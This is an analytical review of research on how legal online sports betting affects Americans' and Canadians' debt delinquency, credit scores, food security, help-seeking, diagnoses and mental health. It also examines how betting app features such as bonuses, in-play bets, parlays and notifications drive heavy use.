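Goss and Mangrum find that online betting raised the delinquency rate by 0.31 percentage points, from a base of 10.71 percent. The increase began about a year after launch and reached half a point after three years, with no sign of leveling off. Allowing for chance, the average effect could be from about 0.1 to 0.5 points.

The table shows the effect in percentage points by age and type of loan, with the rate before legalization in brackets.

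| Age | Car loans | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | +0.55 (9.80) | +1.02 (12.85) |
| 40 to 64 | +0.51 (7.00) | +0.09 (9.96) |
| Over 65 | +0.06 (4.87) | −0.21 (4.76) |

The credit card effect for people under 40 is the only one here that is clearly too large to be chance. The car loan effects for the two younger groups are borderline. Still, the pattern is consistent with betting being the cause, since most bettors are young and few are over 65. A weak state economy could produce a similar pattern, because younger workers lose jobs more easily and have fewer savings, but it would probably also raise card delinquencies among people in their fifties.

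Betting explains the credit score results less well. The median score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.90 points in the county data and by a statistically significant 1.07 points in a larger data set organized by ZIP code. But the fall was only 0.46 points, and statistically insignificant, among people under 40, compared with 1.65 points among those aged 40 to 64 and 1.00 among those over 65. The authors explain that a missed payment lowers a high score by more points than a low one, and older people have higher scores. But people over 65 did not miss more payments, so something other than betting may account for part of the fall in scores.

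The Fed study by Goss and Mangrum finds no rise in bankruptcies or foreclosures. An NPR report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026) contrasts this with the 10 percent rise in bankruptcies that Hollenbeck and colleagues found after online access. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Goss and Mangrum count everyone with a bankruptcy anywhere on their credit report, about 3 percent of people, and a bankruptcy stays there for years. Hollenbeck and colleagues measure a much rarer event, presumably new filings each quarter, with a rate of 0.072 percent. One extra filing per 10,000 people per quarter would add 0.12 percentage points to the Fed measure over three years. The standard error on that measure is 0.18 points, so the Fed study could easily have missed an increase of this size.

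### The effect on each new bettor

Dividing Goss and Mangrum's population effect by their take-up of 3.1 percent gives the effect per new bettor:

0.31 ÷ 0.031 = 10 percentage points

Of every 100 people who took up betting, ten fell at least 90 days behind on a debt who would otherwise have kept up. Sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17. *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics blog post on the study, describes the increase of ten as roughly a doubling of the baseline rate. But that baseline covers all adults, and young people were already behind on their debts more often.

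The same division gives 26 points for people under 40, or 13 if their take-up is twice the average. All these effects are large but possible. A bettor in the top third by deposits can lose hundreds of dollars in a season, and a borrower who misses three car payments in a row counts as delinquent.

A 12-point fall in the average credit score fails the same test:

12 ÷ 0.031 ≈ 387 points per new bettor

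The average credit score in Hollenbeck and colleagues' panel was 715 before legalization, so a 387-point loss would have left the typical new bettor at about 328, close to the bottom of the scale. People who started below 600, who were the worst affected according to the published paper, could not have lost 387 points, because the scale stops at 300.

Counting bettors more broadly lowers the implied loss per bettor, but it is still too large to be plausible. Hollenbeck and colleagues say that about 8 percent of households in Baker and colleagues' sample used betting apps, which implies a loss of 150 points each. In states with legal online betting, the share was 13.9 percent, which implies 86 points each. But a third of those households deposited almost nothing. If the harm fell on the third that deposited nearly all the money, each of those households would have lost about 260 points.

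The division would be wrong if betting also lowered the scores of people who don't bet. Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) suggested how this could happen. Lenders cannot tell who gambles, so they may treat everyone in a betting state as riskier and cut their credit limits, which can lower scores. But the study found that card limits fell by only 2.7 percent. The drop also began right after legalization, before lenders could have seen many new defaults, so it may have had another cause.

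The published paper's two score estimates are also hard to reconcile. In the 2024 version, the estimate for any legal betting included the period after a state launched online betting. If the published version does the same, and online betting was available for only half of the time betting was counted as legal, online betting would contribute −6 points to the overall average. Retail betting would then have to raise credit scores by more than 5 points to bring the average back to −0.7.

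The published delinquency figures are much more believable. Before legalization, 1.85 percent of the panel had a delinquent credit card and 1.4 percent had a delinquent car loan, so rises of 27 and 25 percent are about 0.5 and 0.35 percentage points. Goss and Mangrum find rises of 0.26 and 0.48 points for all ages. The match is rough because the studies define delinquency differently and the base rates may have changed in the published paper, but both sets of numbers pass the scaling test.

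The test does not work for the Fed study's 1-point fall in the median score. The median is the score of the person in the middle of the ranking, so it depends on how many people drop from the upper half to the lower half, not on how far they drop. In Hollenbeck and colleagues' panel, half of all people had scores between 649 and 798, so about 3 people in every 1,000 sat at each point on the scale near the middle. If 3 people per 1,000 fell from above the middle to below it, the median would drop by about 1 point, whether each of them had lost 50 points or 400. Dividing 1 point by the take-up rate to get "32 points per new bettor" would therefore be meaningless. For the same reason, the Fed median cannot by itself rule out a 12-point fall in the mean.

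### More harm than betting across the border

Goss and Mangrum also estimate what happened in counties where betting was illegal but a legal state was within 15 miles. These results raise a difficulty for the whole study:

| Effect | Legal counties | Illegal counties near a legal state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people betting | +3.09 points | +0.44 points | 14% |
| Deposits per person per quarter | +$45.95 | +$6.68 | 15% |
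| Delinquency rate | +0.31 points | +0.18 points | 58% |

If betting caused the missed payments, a seventh as much betting should cause roughly a seventh as much harm. Dividing the 0.18-point increase in missed payments by the 0.44 percent of people who bet across the border gives 41 percentage points per cross-border bettor, four times the figure for bettors in legal states.

One proposed explanation for the gap is that legal states spend some of their betting taxes on helplines, support groups and education, which residents of neighboring states may not get. These services would have to prevent about three-quarters of the harm to account for it, which is a lot to expect. Another possibility is that people willing to drive across a state line to bet are more compulsive gamblers, but on average they did not deposit more than other bettors. The data also cover only online deposits, so they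 miss cash bets at casinos across the border.

Chance could explain the overall result. The 0.18-point estimate has a standard error of 0.14, so the true effect could be the 0.04 points that the betting figures would predict. Chance is a less convincing explanation for people under 40. In the border counties, their card delinquencies rose by 1.25 points and their car loan delinquencies by 0.78 points. Both increases are statistically significant and larger than those in the legal counties.

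The remaining possibility is that the comparison counties were unusual. Goss and Mangrum measure both effects largely against the same group. If borrowers in those counties did better after 2020 for some unrelated reason, both estimates would be too high by a similar amount. Suppose the true border effect is 14 percent of the true direct effect, and both estimates include the same error:

direct effect + error = 0.31
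0.14 × direct effect + error = 0.18

The direct effect is then 0.15 points, with an error of 0.16, which halves the harm to about 5 percentage points per new bettor. For card debt among people under 40, the same calculation gives a direct effect slightly below zero, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that betting did no harm. Prediction markets could push the estimates the other way. The study does not count bets placed there, as CBS News points out, and residents of the comparison counties can place them too.

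The best-supported estimate is that legalization raised serious delinquency by about 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points across all adults, or 5 to 10 percentage points per new bettor, and lowered the average credit score by perhaps 1 to 3 points. The 12-point figure is not reliable enough to use without an explanation.

The border results also affect the paper's forecasts for states that had not legalized by early 2025. Goss and Mangrum estimate how many delinquencies legalization would add by subtracting those that cross-border betting has already caused. In Missouri, whose two largest cities lie on the borders of legal states, they predict about 2,200 more people behind on car loans and 2,200 more behind on credit cards. For Texas, where most people live far from a legal state, the figures are about 37,000 and 66,500. If the border effect is partly an error, the Missouri forecast is too low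 compared with the Texas one.

### Raw state figures and other objections

Mandel argues that the harm is too small to see in state totals. He compared 2019 with 2024 in 15 states and the District of Columbia, all early adopters of online betting. Consumer bankruptcies fell by 40 percent there and by 34 percent nationally. Average FICO credit scores rose by 12.5 points in the early adopters and 12.4 points nationally.

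These comparisons are crude. The national average includes the early adopters, and two dates are not enough to tell whether the states were already on different trends. Mandel contrasts New Jersey, where bankruptcies fell by 49 percent, with Alabama, where online betting is illegal and bankruptcies fell by 28 percent. But in Oregon, another early adopter, they fell by only 27 percent. Comparisons like these could easily miss a 0.3-point rise in delinquency or a 2-point fall in scores.

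A 12-point fall in credit scores does not fit the state averages, because without online betting the early adopters' scores would have had to rise by about 24 points, twice the national average. The published 25 percent rise in bankruptcies is hard to reconcile with the averages for the same reason. Without betting, bankruptcies in the early adopters would have had to fall by about 52 percent, compared with 34 percent nationally. This is possible if the rise came late or if these states were recovering faster anyway, but it would be a large coincidence.

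Reason Foundation's *Legalizing sports betting is the right call* argues that a 0.3 percent fall in credit scores is "too benign to be causal". But the size of an average effect has no bearing on whether it is causal, and serious harm to a few bettors would produce a small average. The article also says the study attributes bankruptcies to the fall in scores, when both result from the same debts.

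Walker and Evans allege "serious methodological problems" in research that probably includes the early version of Hollenbeck and colleagues' paper. The county clustering and the changing estimates give this criticism some support. But the Fed study, the closest thing to an independent replication, also finds more people behind on their loans, using a different credit bureau panel, more recent data and a different estimator.

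### Households short of food

Missed payments take a year or more to show up in credit reports. Guo and colleagues looked for a quicker sign of hardship in a federal survey that asked households every two weeks whether they had enough to eat. They estimated the effect of legal betting by using the different times at which states legalized it between 2021 and 2023. Among working-age adults without a college degree, the share with enough food fell by 2.1 percent. The effect was larger for households with adults aged 25 to 44, the ages when betting is most common, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Guo and colleagues found signs that the decline came from financial distress rather than worse mental health or less work.

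They convert the 2.1 percent into a fall of 10.5 percent among active bettors by assuming that one in five people in the group bet. If only 8 percent bet, as in Baker and colleagues' sample of households, the fall would be 26 percent. With Goss and Mangrum's 3.1 percent, it would be 68 percent, meaning that most new bettors went short of food. People who bet a few dollars a month on their phones are unlikely to go hungry because of it, so probably either betting is much more common among adults without degrees than these counts suggest, or the estimate is too high.

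The timing of the effect is better evidence than its size. The effect fades after each football season, as it would if people ran short of food while betting heavily. But heating bills rise and fall at nearly the same times of year, so if the states that legalized in those years were colder than the comparison states, a winter of high fuel prices could produce a similar pattern.

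## Addiction and mental health after legalization

Credit reports can show how betting affects a household's finances, but not whether the bettor has lost control. Psychiatrists diagnose gambling disorder when a person has at least four of nine symptoms within a year. The symptoms include chasing losses, needing bigger bets for the same excitement, lying about gambling and failing to cut down. The National Council on Problem Gambling, a nonprofit, estimates that 1 percent of American adults have a severe gambling problem in a given year and another 2 to 3 percent have a mild or moderate one.

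No public body keeps a count of new cases, so researchers rely mostly on help-seeking measures, such as searches, helpline calls and clinic visits. Each depends on two quantities:

people seeking help = people with a gambling problem × share of them who seek help

Legalization can increase both problem gambling and calls to helplines. It brings new bettors, along with advertisements that carry a helpline number, so people who already had a problem may call for the first time. Defenders of the industry attribute most of the increase in calls to the advertisements and wider awareness.

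### Searches and helpline calls

Yeola and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025) studied internet searches about gambling addiction, such as "Am I addicted to gambling?" (Michigan Public, 2025). They compared searches up to June 2024 with a projection of the trend from before the *Murphy* ruling. Searches were 23 percent above the projection nationally, and HealthDay's *Legalized Sportsbooks Tied to More Searches for Gambling Addiction* (2025) lists increases of 34 to 50 percent in four states. Online betting had a larger effect than retail betting. In Pennsylvania, searches rose by 33 percent after retail sportsbooks opened and by 61 percent after online betting began.

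The national projection has no comparison states, so its estimate of legalization's effect also includes the effect of anything else that made people curious about gambling addiction after 2018, such as news coverage. Reason's *Gambling Addiction Isn't Surging* also objects that search data don't show who is searching or why. A student writing an essay may type the same words as a bettor in trouble.

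Calls to the national helpline rose from 32,666 in 2019 to 83,660 in 2023. Calling takes more effort than searching, but calls, like searches, don't reliably show how many people have a gambling problem. The council itself warns against using them for that estimate, and according to Reason, some callers want help placing a bet.

In *Let It Ride!*, Greenwood, Ozer and Gopal used a difference-in-differences design to separate the effect of legalization from the national rise in calls. Calls increased after states legalized online betting but not after they legalized physical sportsbooks, and the harm was greater among young, unmarried men with less education. *Is legalized sports betting a safe bet?* (2026), an article from Greenwood's business school, the Costello College of Business, treats the rise in calls as a telltale sign of addiction. That goes further than the design allows, because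 comparing states removes the effect of nationwide changes in awareness but not the effect of local advertising campaigns, which come with online launches but mostly not with retail counters in casinos.

*Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur, 2024) sorts 14 legalizing states into five groups by type of law. Helpline calls rose in every group except Michigan, which ran its own helpline at the time. In the paper's monthly data, calls in New York jumped fourfold when online betting became legal. Gambling problems usually take months or years to develop, so such a sudden jump must have come mostly from people who already had a problem or who called for some other reason.

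Small numbers of calls do not prove that the harm is small, either. Reason Foundation's *Florida’s surge in gambling helpline calls isn’t what it seems* compares the state's calls with its population. Calls about online gambling rose from about 588 to 1,400 a year among 23 million residents, or from roughly three per 100,000 people to six. But if 1 percent of Floridians, or about 1,000 per 100,000, have a severe problem, hardly any of them call in a given year, so the number of calls cannot show whether there is an epidemic.

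### Spending above a share of income

Taylor and colleagues also measured gambling spending, using card records of 717,724 people who had used an online gambling company between 2019 and 2023. The records include deposits and withdrawals but not individual bets or symptoms, so the researchers defined a "rate of irresponsible gambling" as the share of these people whose net gambling spending in a month exceeds a given percentage of their income.

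The thresholds were 1, 5, 10 and 15 percent of income. The lowest comes from a Canadian review of 11 surveys, in which gambling harms rose more steeply once people spent over 1 percent of their income. At the sample's median income of $104,600, the 1 percent threshold is $87 a month and the 10 percent threshold is $872. The 1 percent threshold is a cautious health guideline and a poor sign of addiction, since 43 percent of the gamblers exceeded it in an average month in which they gambled. Someone who regularly loses a tenth of their income is much more likely to be in trouble.

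To estimate the effect of legalization, the study compared the 14 states that legalized betting with 18 whose laws did not change during the period. It used a generalized synthetic control, a method that does not require the usual parallel trends assumption. The method first extracts the patterns that the 18 comparison states share over time, such as a peak in each football season. It then uses each legalizing state's data from before launch to measure how strongly that state follows each pattern, and projects the state's figures forward from those patterns. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual figure and the projection.

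Legalization raised the share of people spending over 1 percent of their income on gambling by 2.9 percentage points; the average share in the comparison states was 2.45 percent. The share spending over 10 percent rose by 0.53 points, where the comparison average was 0.46 percent, and two common staggered difference-in-differences estimators gave the same increase. That increase was about five times larger in the poorest third of the sample than in the richest third. Spending at these levels rose more in Michigan and Connecticut, which also legalized online casinos, so the results don't reflect sports betting alone.

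These estimates are probably too low because the 18 comparison states include New Jersey, where betting was still growing after its 2018 launch. That makes this one of the "forbidden" comparisons.

McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur have since revised their 2024 paper twice. In *The Effects of Sports Betting Legalization on Irresponsible Gambling* (2025), the share of people over the 1 percent threshold rose from 0.2 to 1.0 percent. The April 2026 revision, *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk*, follows 1.2 million people and puts the rise at 0.78 percentage points. The estimate probably fell from 2.9 points because the sample changed. The 2024 sample contained only people who gambled at some point, and the 0.2 percent starting rate in the 2025 version suggests a much broader group.

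The 2026 version is better evidence of lasting trouble because it follows people over time. About 42 percent of the increase came from people who crossed the threshold quarter after quarter, and that part kept growing while one-time crossings declined. A bettor who overspends repeatedly is more likely to have lost control than one who does so once. People who repeatedly crossed the threshold tended to have lower incomes and to have gambled before the launch. New users accounted for about a fifth of the rise in participation and under 12 percent of the rise in spending.

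If legal apps mostly lead people who already gambled to bet more, some of those people will develop a problem without being counted as new bettors. That would help explain the increase in help-seeking, and it would also make it more likely that the credit studies overstate the harm per new bettor.

### Suicide

In *Let It Ride!*, Greenwood and colleagues found that suicides rose with the legalization of online betting. Taylor and colleagues instead estimated a slight decrease, but their margins of error include zero, and they describe this evidence as inconclusive.

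Taylor and colleagues could not have detected a moderate effect with their data. No death record in their federal data carried a code for gambling, so they could examine only total suicides. In one study of case notes that they cite, about 4 percent of suicides were related to gambling. If legalization increased those deaths by half, total suicides would rise by 2 percent. They could rule out a rise of 2 percent for the group of states with the most precise estimate, but only a rise of 16 percent for the group with the least precise estimate.

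The scaling test from the credit studies also applies here. The suicide rate in the comparison states was about 18 per 100,000 people a year. A 5 percent rise would add 0.9 deaths per 100,000. If all of those deaths were among new bettors, with take-up at 3.1 percent, that would be:

0.9 ÷ 0.031 ≈ 29 extra deaths per 100,000 new bettors

Their risk would have to more than double. The true multiple would be smaller, because young men have a higher rate to begin with and some deaths might be among existing gamblers or relatives. Even so, the effect among bettors would have to be extreme to appear reliably in state totals. The positive result in *Let It Ride!* needs replication with records that identify gambling, and the null result does not show that betting is safe.

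### Diagnoses in medical records

A diagnosis is stricter evidence than a helpline call because it requires a clinician's judgment. *Gambling Disorder Diagnoses Have Risen More Than 60%* (Bartelt, Cox and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of more than 197 million American adults from hospitals and clinics that use Epic's software. The table gives the number of patients with a gambling disorder diagnosis per 100,000 patients in a quarter.

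| | Early 2018 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that legalized sports betting | 3.0 | 4.8 | +1.8 |
| Other states | 3.1 | 2.2 | −0.9 |

Rates more than doubled among people aged 18 to 29, the largest proportional rise of any age group. They rose in both sexes, with a wider gap between men and women under 50.

Subtracting the two changes gives 2.7 per 100,000, but this is a descriptive comparison, not an estimate of legalization's effect. The states legalized over seven years, so if legal betting caused the diagnoses, diagnoses should have risen in New Jersey years before they rose in Ohio. But Bartelt and colleagues found that they rose at about the same time across the legalizing states, and say that no single legal event can explain the trends. They suggest that the growth of prediction markets may be one reason. That explanation does not fit the rest of their data, because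 people can use prediction markets in every state, and diagnoses fell in the states without legal betting.

The industry attributes the rise in diagnoses to doctors being more alert to gambling. Bartelt and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Roughly 1,000 in every 100,000 adults have a severe problem, and doctors recorded a diagnosis for 4.8 of them per quarter, or about one in 200. A small improvement in screening could double that rate without any new cases. But diagnoses fell in states that didn't legalize betting, so doctors would have to have become more alert only in the states that did. That could have happened if those states spent betting taxes on training and treatment.

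### Treatment for depression and anxiety

People with gambling disorder have depression and anxiety about three times as often as other people, and heavy losses can also distress people who would never meet the criteria for a diagnosis. *Is legal online sports betting tied to rising anxiety and depression treatment?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a *JAMA Psychiatry* study in which Westermeyer and his colleagues looked for this wider effect in insurance claims. They compared 22 states that legalized online betting between 2018 and 2022 with 13 that had no legal sports betting by the end of 2023. The claims cover nearly 62 million person-years from 2016 to 2023 for adults aged 18 to 64 with employer insurance.

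Outpatient visits and prescriptions for depression and anxiety rose modestly and gradually after legalization, most consistently among men. The largest increase was 7.2 percent (Tupikova, 2026, *Johns Hopkins Study Ties Legal Online Sports Betting to Up to 7.2%*). Emergency visits and hospital stays for these conditions showed no statistically significant change.

Insurance claims are less likely than helpline calls to rise because of greater awareness alone, since betting advertisements do not tell people to ask for antidepressants. The gradual growth in claims also matches that of missed payments, which took a year to appear. But new bettors alone are unlikely to account for the largest estimate, a 7.2 percent rise. If 15 percent of insured adults receive such treatment in a year, that rise would add 1.1 percentage points, equal to about a third of all the people whom legalization drew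 into betting. The increase could include spouses, or existing patients who made more visits, but state differences in the spread of remote therapy during the pandemic could also explain part of it. Claims from employer insurance also miss the unemployed and many of the poorest workers, who are the most likely to spend a dangerous share of their income on betting.

Earlier surveys on mental health give contradictory results. *Gambling and Substance Use* (Dasgupta and Ghimire, 2026) reviews one in which legalization reduced the likelihood of poor mental health by 5.5 percentage points among men aged 18 to 24 and raised it by 3.8 points among men aged 30 to 34. It is hard to see why betting apps would help men of 24 and harm men of 30. Researchers who divide a sample into many small groups often find both positive and negative effects by chance.

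Dasgupta and Ghimire used federal health survey data from 2016 to 2023 and a method designed for policies that states adopt at different times. They found no effect of legalization on smoking or drinking across all adults. Among men aged 35 and under who already binge drank, online betting added 0.46 binge-drinking days a month to an average of 4.6, a rise of about 10 percent. One obvious explanation is that people who bet on a game are more likely to watch it, often in a bar. Baker and colleagues found that frequent bettors spent more in bars.

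But Dasgupta and Ghimire tested ten outcomes under two definitions of legal betting, and on average one test in twenty will look significant by chance. The result also covers only men who reported binge drinking in the past month. If legalization changed which men binged, the group's average could rise without anyone drinking more. The result is suggestive evidence for a small group of young men, and the null result for the population is more secure.

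### Emergency visits and helpline contacts in Ontario

The largest increases in severe cases come from Canada. The federal government legalized single-event bets in August 2021, and in April 2022 Ontario let private companies compete with its government betting site. The University of Toronto's *Emergency room visits for gambling disorders doubled following expansion of online market* describes the university's 14-year study of emergency department visits in which doctors recorded a gambling disorder. By the end of the study, visits were 154 percent above the expected number among males aged 10 to 29, and 116 percent above it among those aged 30 to 44. Visits by women did not change. Almost a third of the visits led to a hospital admission.

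These percentages are based on only 952 visits over the 14 years, or about 68 a year in a province of some 16 million people. That explains why the American claims study (Westermeyer et al.) could find no change in emergency care while Ontario's visits doubled. The American study counted visits for depression and anxiety, which are so common that another 70 or so a year would not be noticeable.

Emergency visits depend less on awareness than helpline calls do, because people in crisis go to hospital whether or not they have seen a helpline advertised. The number of visits recorded as gambling-related still depends on doctors asking about gambling. Over 70 percent of the visits involved another mental health condition or heavy substance use, and a busy doctor could easily have recorded only that. But if doctors had started asking everyone, they would have found more women with gambling problems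 too.

The researchers projected the number of visits from earlier years and compared it with the actual number (Semuels, 2026, *Gambling Is Sending More People to the ER*). The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison province, so the estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed for young men in Ontario after 2021. Forrest, the study's first author, calls the rise "a bit of a warning signal" of wider harm.

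*Help-seeking for gambling problems following expansion of Ontario's online gambling market* (Forrest, Talarico and colleagues, 2026) counted 37,087 contacts about gambling to Ontario's addiction helpline between 2012 and September 2025. The average monthly rate was 13.4 contacts per million people aged 15 and over before the government opened its own online gambling site in 2015, 17.0 after that, and 26.2 after private companies entered the market. The increase occurred almost entirely among males aged 15 to 44.

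By September 2025, according to their model, the two expansions had added 20.8 contacts per million a month (95 percent confidence interval 8.5 to 33.2), an increase of 198 percent. The percentage depends on where the rate would have gone without online gambling. These figures imply that it would have fallen from 13.4 to about 10.5. If it had stayed at 13.4, the September 2025 rate of about 31 would be an increase of 134 percent. Both increases are large, but extrapolating from a period that ended ten years earlier adds a good deal of uncertainty.

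*The Rise of Online Betting in Ontario*, an earlier study of the province's problem gambling helpline, found a significant rise in calls about online gambling after the market expanded, but no significant change for the other games it examined. This is some evidence that the rise was not just a result of advertisements making the helpline better known, which would have prompted more calls from slot machine players too. The evidence is limited because the companies were advertising online betting and may have reached mainly people who already used it.

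Legal betting grew much faster than helpline contacts. Scimex's *Online gambling changes in Canada linked to a huge increase* reports that legal monthly wagers rose by 654 percent from April 2022 to August 2025 and active accounts by 239 percent, while the average rate of helpline contacts was 54 percent higher after privatization than before. Some customers had moved from unlicensed sites, so total betting grew less than the legal figures imply. But Myran, one of the helpline study's researchers, told Global News that the contacts may be "the tip of the iceberg".

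In the interview *Number of Young Men Seeking Help for Gambling Problems Skyrockets in Ontario*, Forrest points out that single-event bets, in-play betting, phone access and heavy marketing all arrived together. He does not claim to know which change was responsible for the increase, and he recommends comparing Ontario with places that did not open a private market.

### How many of the cases are new

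Only surveys that ask a random sample of people about their symptoms count cases whether or not anyone seeks help. The industry relies on these surveys. Speaking for the industry, Kudon said in a statement to CBS News that state-sponsored surveys in Connecticut and Indiana found no increase in problem gambling after online betting became legal. Reason cites New Jersey, where the rate was 6.3 percent in 2017 and 5.6 percent in 2021. But *The explosion of sports betting is fueling a new public health crisis* (Center for Health Journalism, 2026) reports that Maryland's rate rose from 4 to 5.7 percent of adults in the 20 months after online betting launched there.

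National surveys do not settle the question either. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Problem gambling* cites the council's 2024 survey, which found risky gambling behavior 27 percent less common than in 2021. But 2021 was a peak, during the pandemic and after many states had legalized sports betting, so the fall doesn't show how 2024 compares with the years before 2018.

The state surveys are probably too small to find the effect that legalization is likely to have. Taylor and colleagues mention research in which 8 percent of gamblers showed signs of addiction. If 8 percent of new bettors developed a severe problem, and 3.1 percent of adults were new bettors, the increase would be:

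0.08 × 3.1 ≈ 0.25 percentage points

That would raise the national rate of severe problems from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, an increase of a quarter. A survey of 3,000 people would have a margin of error of about 0.36 points on the 1 percent figure alone. To detect the change reliably, researchers would need to survey about 28,000 people before legalization and another 28,000 after. A normal state survey could therefore show no change even if there were many thousands of new cases.

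Maryland's increase is implausibly large if it came only from new bettors. If take-up there was 3.1 percent, a rise of 1.7 percentage points would mean that over half of new bettors developed a problem. Either many existing gamblers also got worse, or chance exaggerated the change.

Reason Foundation also cites a 2025 study that followed sports bettors over time and found no significant difference in the severity of their gambling problems between states that legalized sports betting and states that did not. The study sampled people who already bet, so it excludes those who start because of legalization. It is better evidence about existing bettors, but McCarthy and colleagues found that existing bettors increased their spending most. The extra spending may not have led to more symptoms, or the study may have been too small to detect an increase.

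The surveys cannot detect modest increases in problem gambling, but they can rule out very large ones. The Center for Health Journalism reports that calls to Connecticut's hotline quadrupled in the months after legalization. If problem gambling had also quadrupled, the state's survey would have detected it. If Kudon describes the survey correctly, most of the extra callers either had a gambling problem before legalization or did not have one at all.

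Online legalization has clearly led more people to seek help, and young men account for most of the increase wherever researchers have broken it down by age and sex. Emergency visits doubled and repeated overspending grew, and advertising alone would not explain either, so new cases have very probably increased too. The number of new cases is still unknown, but a rise of about a quarter fits both the flat survey results and the likely take-up, while a several-fold rise like the one in calls for help does not.

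## How betting apps produce heavy use

McCarthy and colleagues found that most of the extra gambling spending after online betting launched came from people who had gambled before. An operator has several chances to influence how much these customers bet, from the first deposit to the message that brings them back the next day, and can check in the app's records whether each attempt worked. Outsiders rarely see those records, so most researchers ask bettors which features they use. From the answers, researchers can learn that heavy bettors use a feature more, but not whether the feature made them bet heavily. The main exception is an Australian trial that randomly assigned bettors to groups to test marketing messages.

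### Signing up and the first bonus

An operator earns nothing from a new account until the customer deposits money, so it has good reason to track how many new customers deposit, how soon and how much. Scientific American's *How ‘Dark Patterns’ in Sports Betting Apps Keep Users Gambling* describes a 2022 audit of ten British gambling apps that found features likely to raise all three numbers. Customers could sign up easily and deposit or bet with one click. The default amount was often above the real minimum, and people tend to stay close to the first number they see. Some apps also required a minimum balance for withdrawals and made accounts difficult to close. The audit shows that these features are common, but not how much they add to deposits.

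Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association told the magazine that sportsbooks use such features partly because they compete with each other and with illegal sites. If he is right, a company that slows down its own app risks losing customers, so no operator has much reason to remove a profitable feature unless its competitors do too.

Operators often offer new customers a matched deposit, adding bonus money to whatever they pay in. *More frequent use of live sports-betting features is associated with increased risk* (Farrell, Bennett and Myles, 2026) reports a survey of 169 Australians who bet at least monthly, 88 percent of whom had received such an offer in the past year. Those at higher risk of gambling harm were more likely to deposit money immediately to qualify.

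More than half of the bettors also said they were more likely to back long shots with bonus money than with their own. This may be partly reasonable, because many bonus bets pay out the winnings but not the stake. At fair odds, a $10 bonus bet is then worth $5 on a coin flip and $9 on a one-in-ten chance.

Field studies of bonuses are mostly observational. The systematic review *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour* includes a study that surveyed bettors repeatedly and found that those who saw more advertisements and offers bet more. Offers to refund losing stakes were among those linked to more betting. But operators may send more offers to people who already bet a lot, which would produce the same result.

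### Faster bets and parlays

In-play betting lets customers bet on events within a game while they watch it. The operator can measure how many bets a customer places per session and how long they wait between bets, both of which affect its income. At the standard price, a customer loses an average of 45 cents on a single $10 bet and about $9 on twenty such bets during the game.

Bettors reportedly place 80 percent of tennis bets after the match has started, according to *The Relationship Between In-Play Betting and Gambling Problems in an Australian Context*. Researchers suspect that this in-play betting is risky because bettors have little time to decide, learn the result quickly and can always find another bet. Jamie Torrance, a psychologist who studies gambling, told Scientific American that sports betting is not as harmful as slot machines but is "moving in that direction".

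Farrell and colleagues compared 85 higher-risk bettors with 84 lower-risk bettors of similar age and sex. The higher-risk group more often bet in-play, streamed matches inside the app and cashed out (settled a bet early for an amount the operator offers). They also bet on about twice as many days, which gave them more chances to use every feature. If that explained the difference, they should also have used parlays more often, but they did not. This makes a specific link with the live features more likely, although people who like novelty might be drawn both to new features and to heavy gambling.

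In-play markets let people bet many times on a single game, so they are one way an app can get people to bet more often. Harris Hagan, a law firm that works for the gambling industry, objects that the in-play label is a distraction and that the potential sign of harm is how often someone bets. The firm has a point, since one bet at half-time is no faster than a bet on the next horse race.

Parlays increase the operator's income in a different way, by raising the margin on each dollar staked. At the standard price, a winning $1 bet returns $1.909. A parlay on four independent coin flips multiplies this return four times, to $13.28, but pays only one time in sixteen:

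13.28 ÷ 16 = 0.83

On average, the operator keeps 17 cents of each dollar bet instead of 4.5. In the few states that report parlays separately, they bring in 60 to 75 percent of sportsbook revenue from 25 to 35 percent of the money staked, according to Stanford IFDM. With sportsbooks keeping 10 percent of all money staked, the midpoints of those ranges imply that they keep about 22 percent of the money staked on parlays and under 5 percent of the rest.

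Parlays have also become much more common. Legal Sports Report's *Kambi*, an article on data from a betting technology supplier, reports that they made up 4 percent of bets placed before the 2020 Super Bowl and 49 percent in 2025. In the same data, 83 percent of the most engaged bettors placed at least one parlay in 2025, compared with 44 percent of the least engaged. That gap could appear even if parlays had no effect on how much people bet, because people who place more bets have more chances to include a parlay. If each bet had a 10 percent chance of being a parlay, someone who placed 6 bets would have a 47 percent chance of including at least one, and someone who placed 17 would have an 83 percent chance.

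### Phones and notifications

Customers can use a phone to bet in bed or at work without anyone noticing. For *Smartphone betting on sports, esports and daily fantasy sports amongst young adults* (2022), Hing, Russell and colleagues asked 267 Australians aged 18 to 29 about their latest betting session every week for ten weeks. Bettors reported more harm from sessions in which they valued privacy, the ability to bet anywhere at any time, or access to promotions and a wide choice of bets. Only phones offer all three. People with a gambling problem may, however, choose to bet privately because they want to hide it. Even after the researchers allowed for these preferences, bets placed by phone were more likely to be impulsive than bets placed by computer.

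*Is all Internet gambling equally problematic* used data on 4,482 Australian gamblers and matched people on measured characteristics such as age and employment. Those who preferred to gamble by computer had fewer problems than those who preferred phones and other devices. Matching could not remove differences in impulsiveness, which the researchers didn't measure.

Apps also let people bet at night. CT Mirror (2024) reports that people with gambling problems, or at risk of them, gamble disproportionately between 3 and 9 a.m. In Farrell and colleagues' survey, higher-risk bettors were much more likely to say that betting kept them from sleeping enough.

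An operator can send notifications, texts or emails to bring back customers who have closed the app, and can measure how many then place a bet. Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, tested the effect of stopping these messages. They recruited regular Australian bettors who were willing to opt out of the messages and randomly assigned about 60 percent to do so with every operator they used. For two weeks, both groups answered a survey every 48 hours. The opt-out group placed 23 percent fewer bets, staked 39 percent less money and reported 67 percent fewer harms, such as feeling distressed about their betting.

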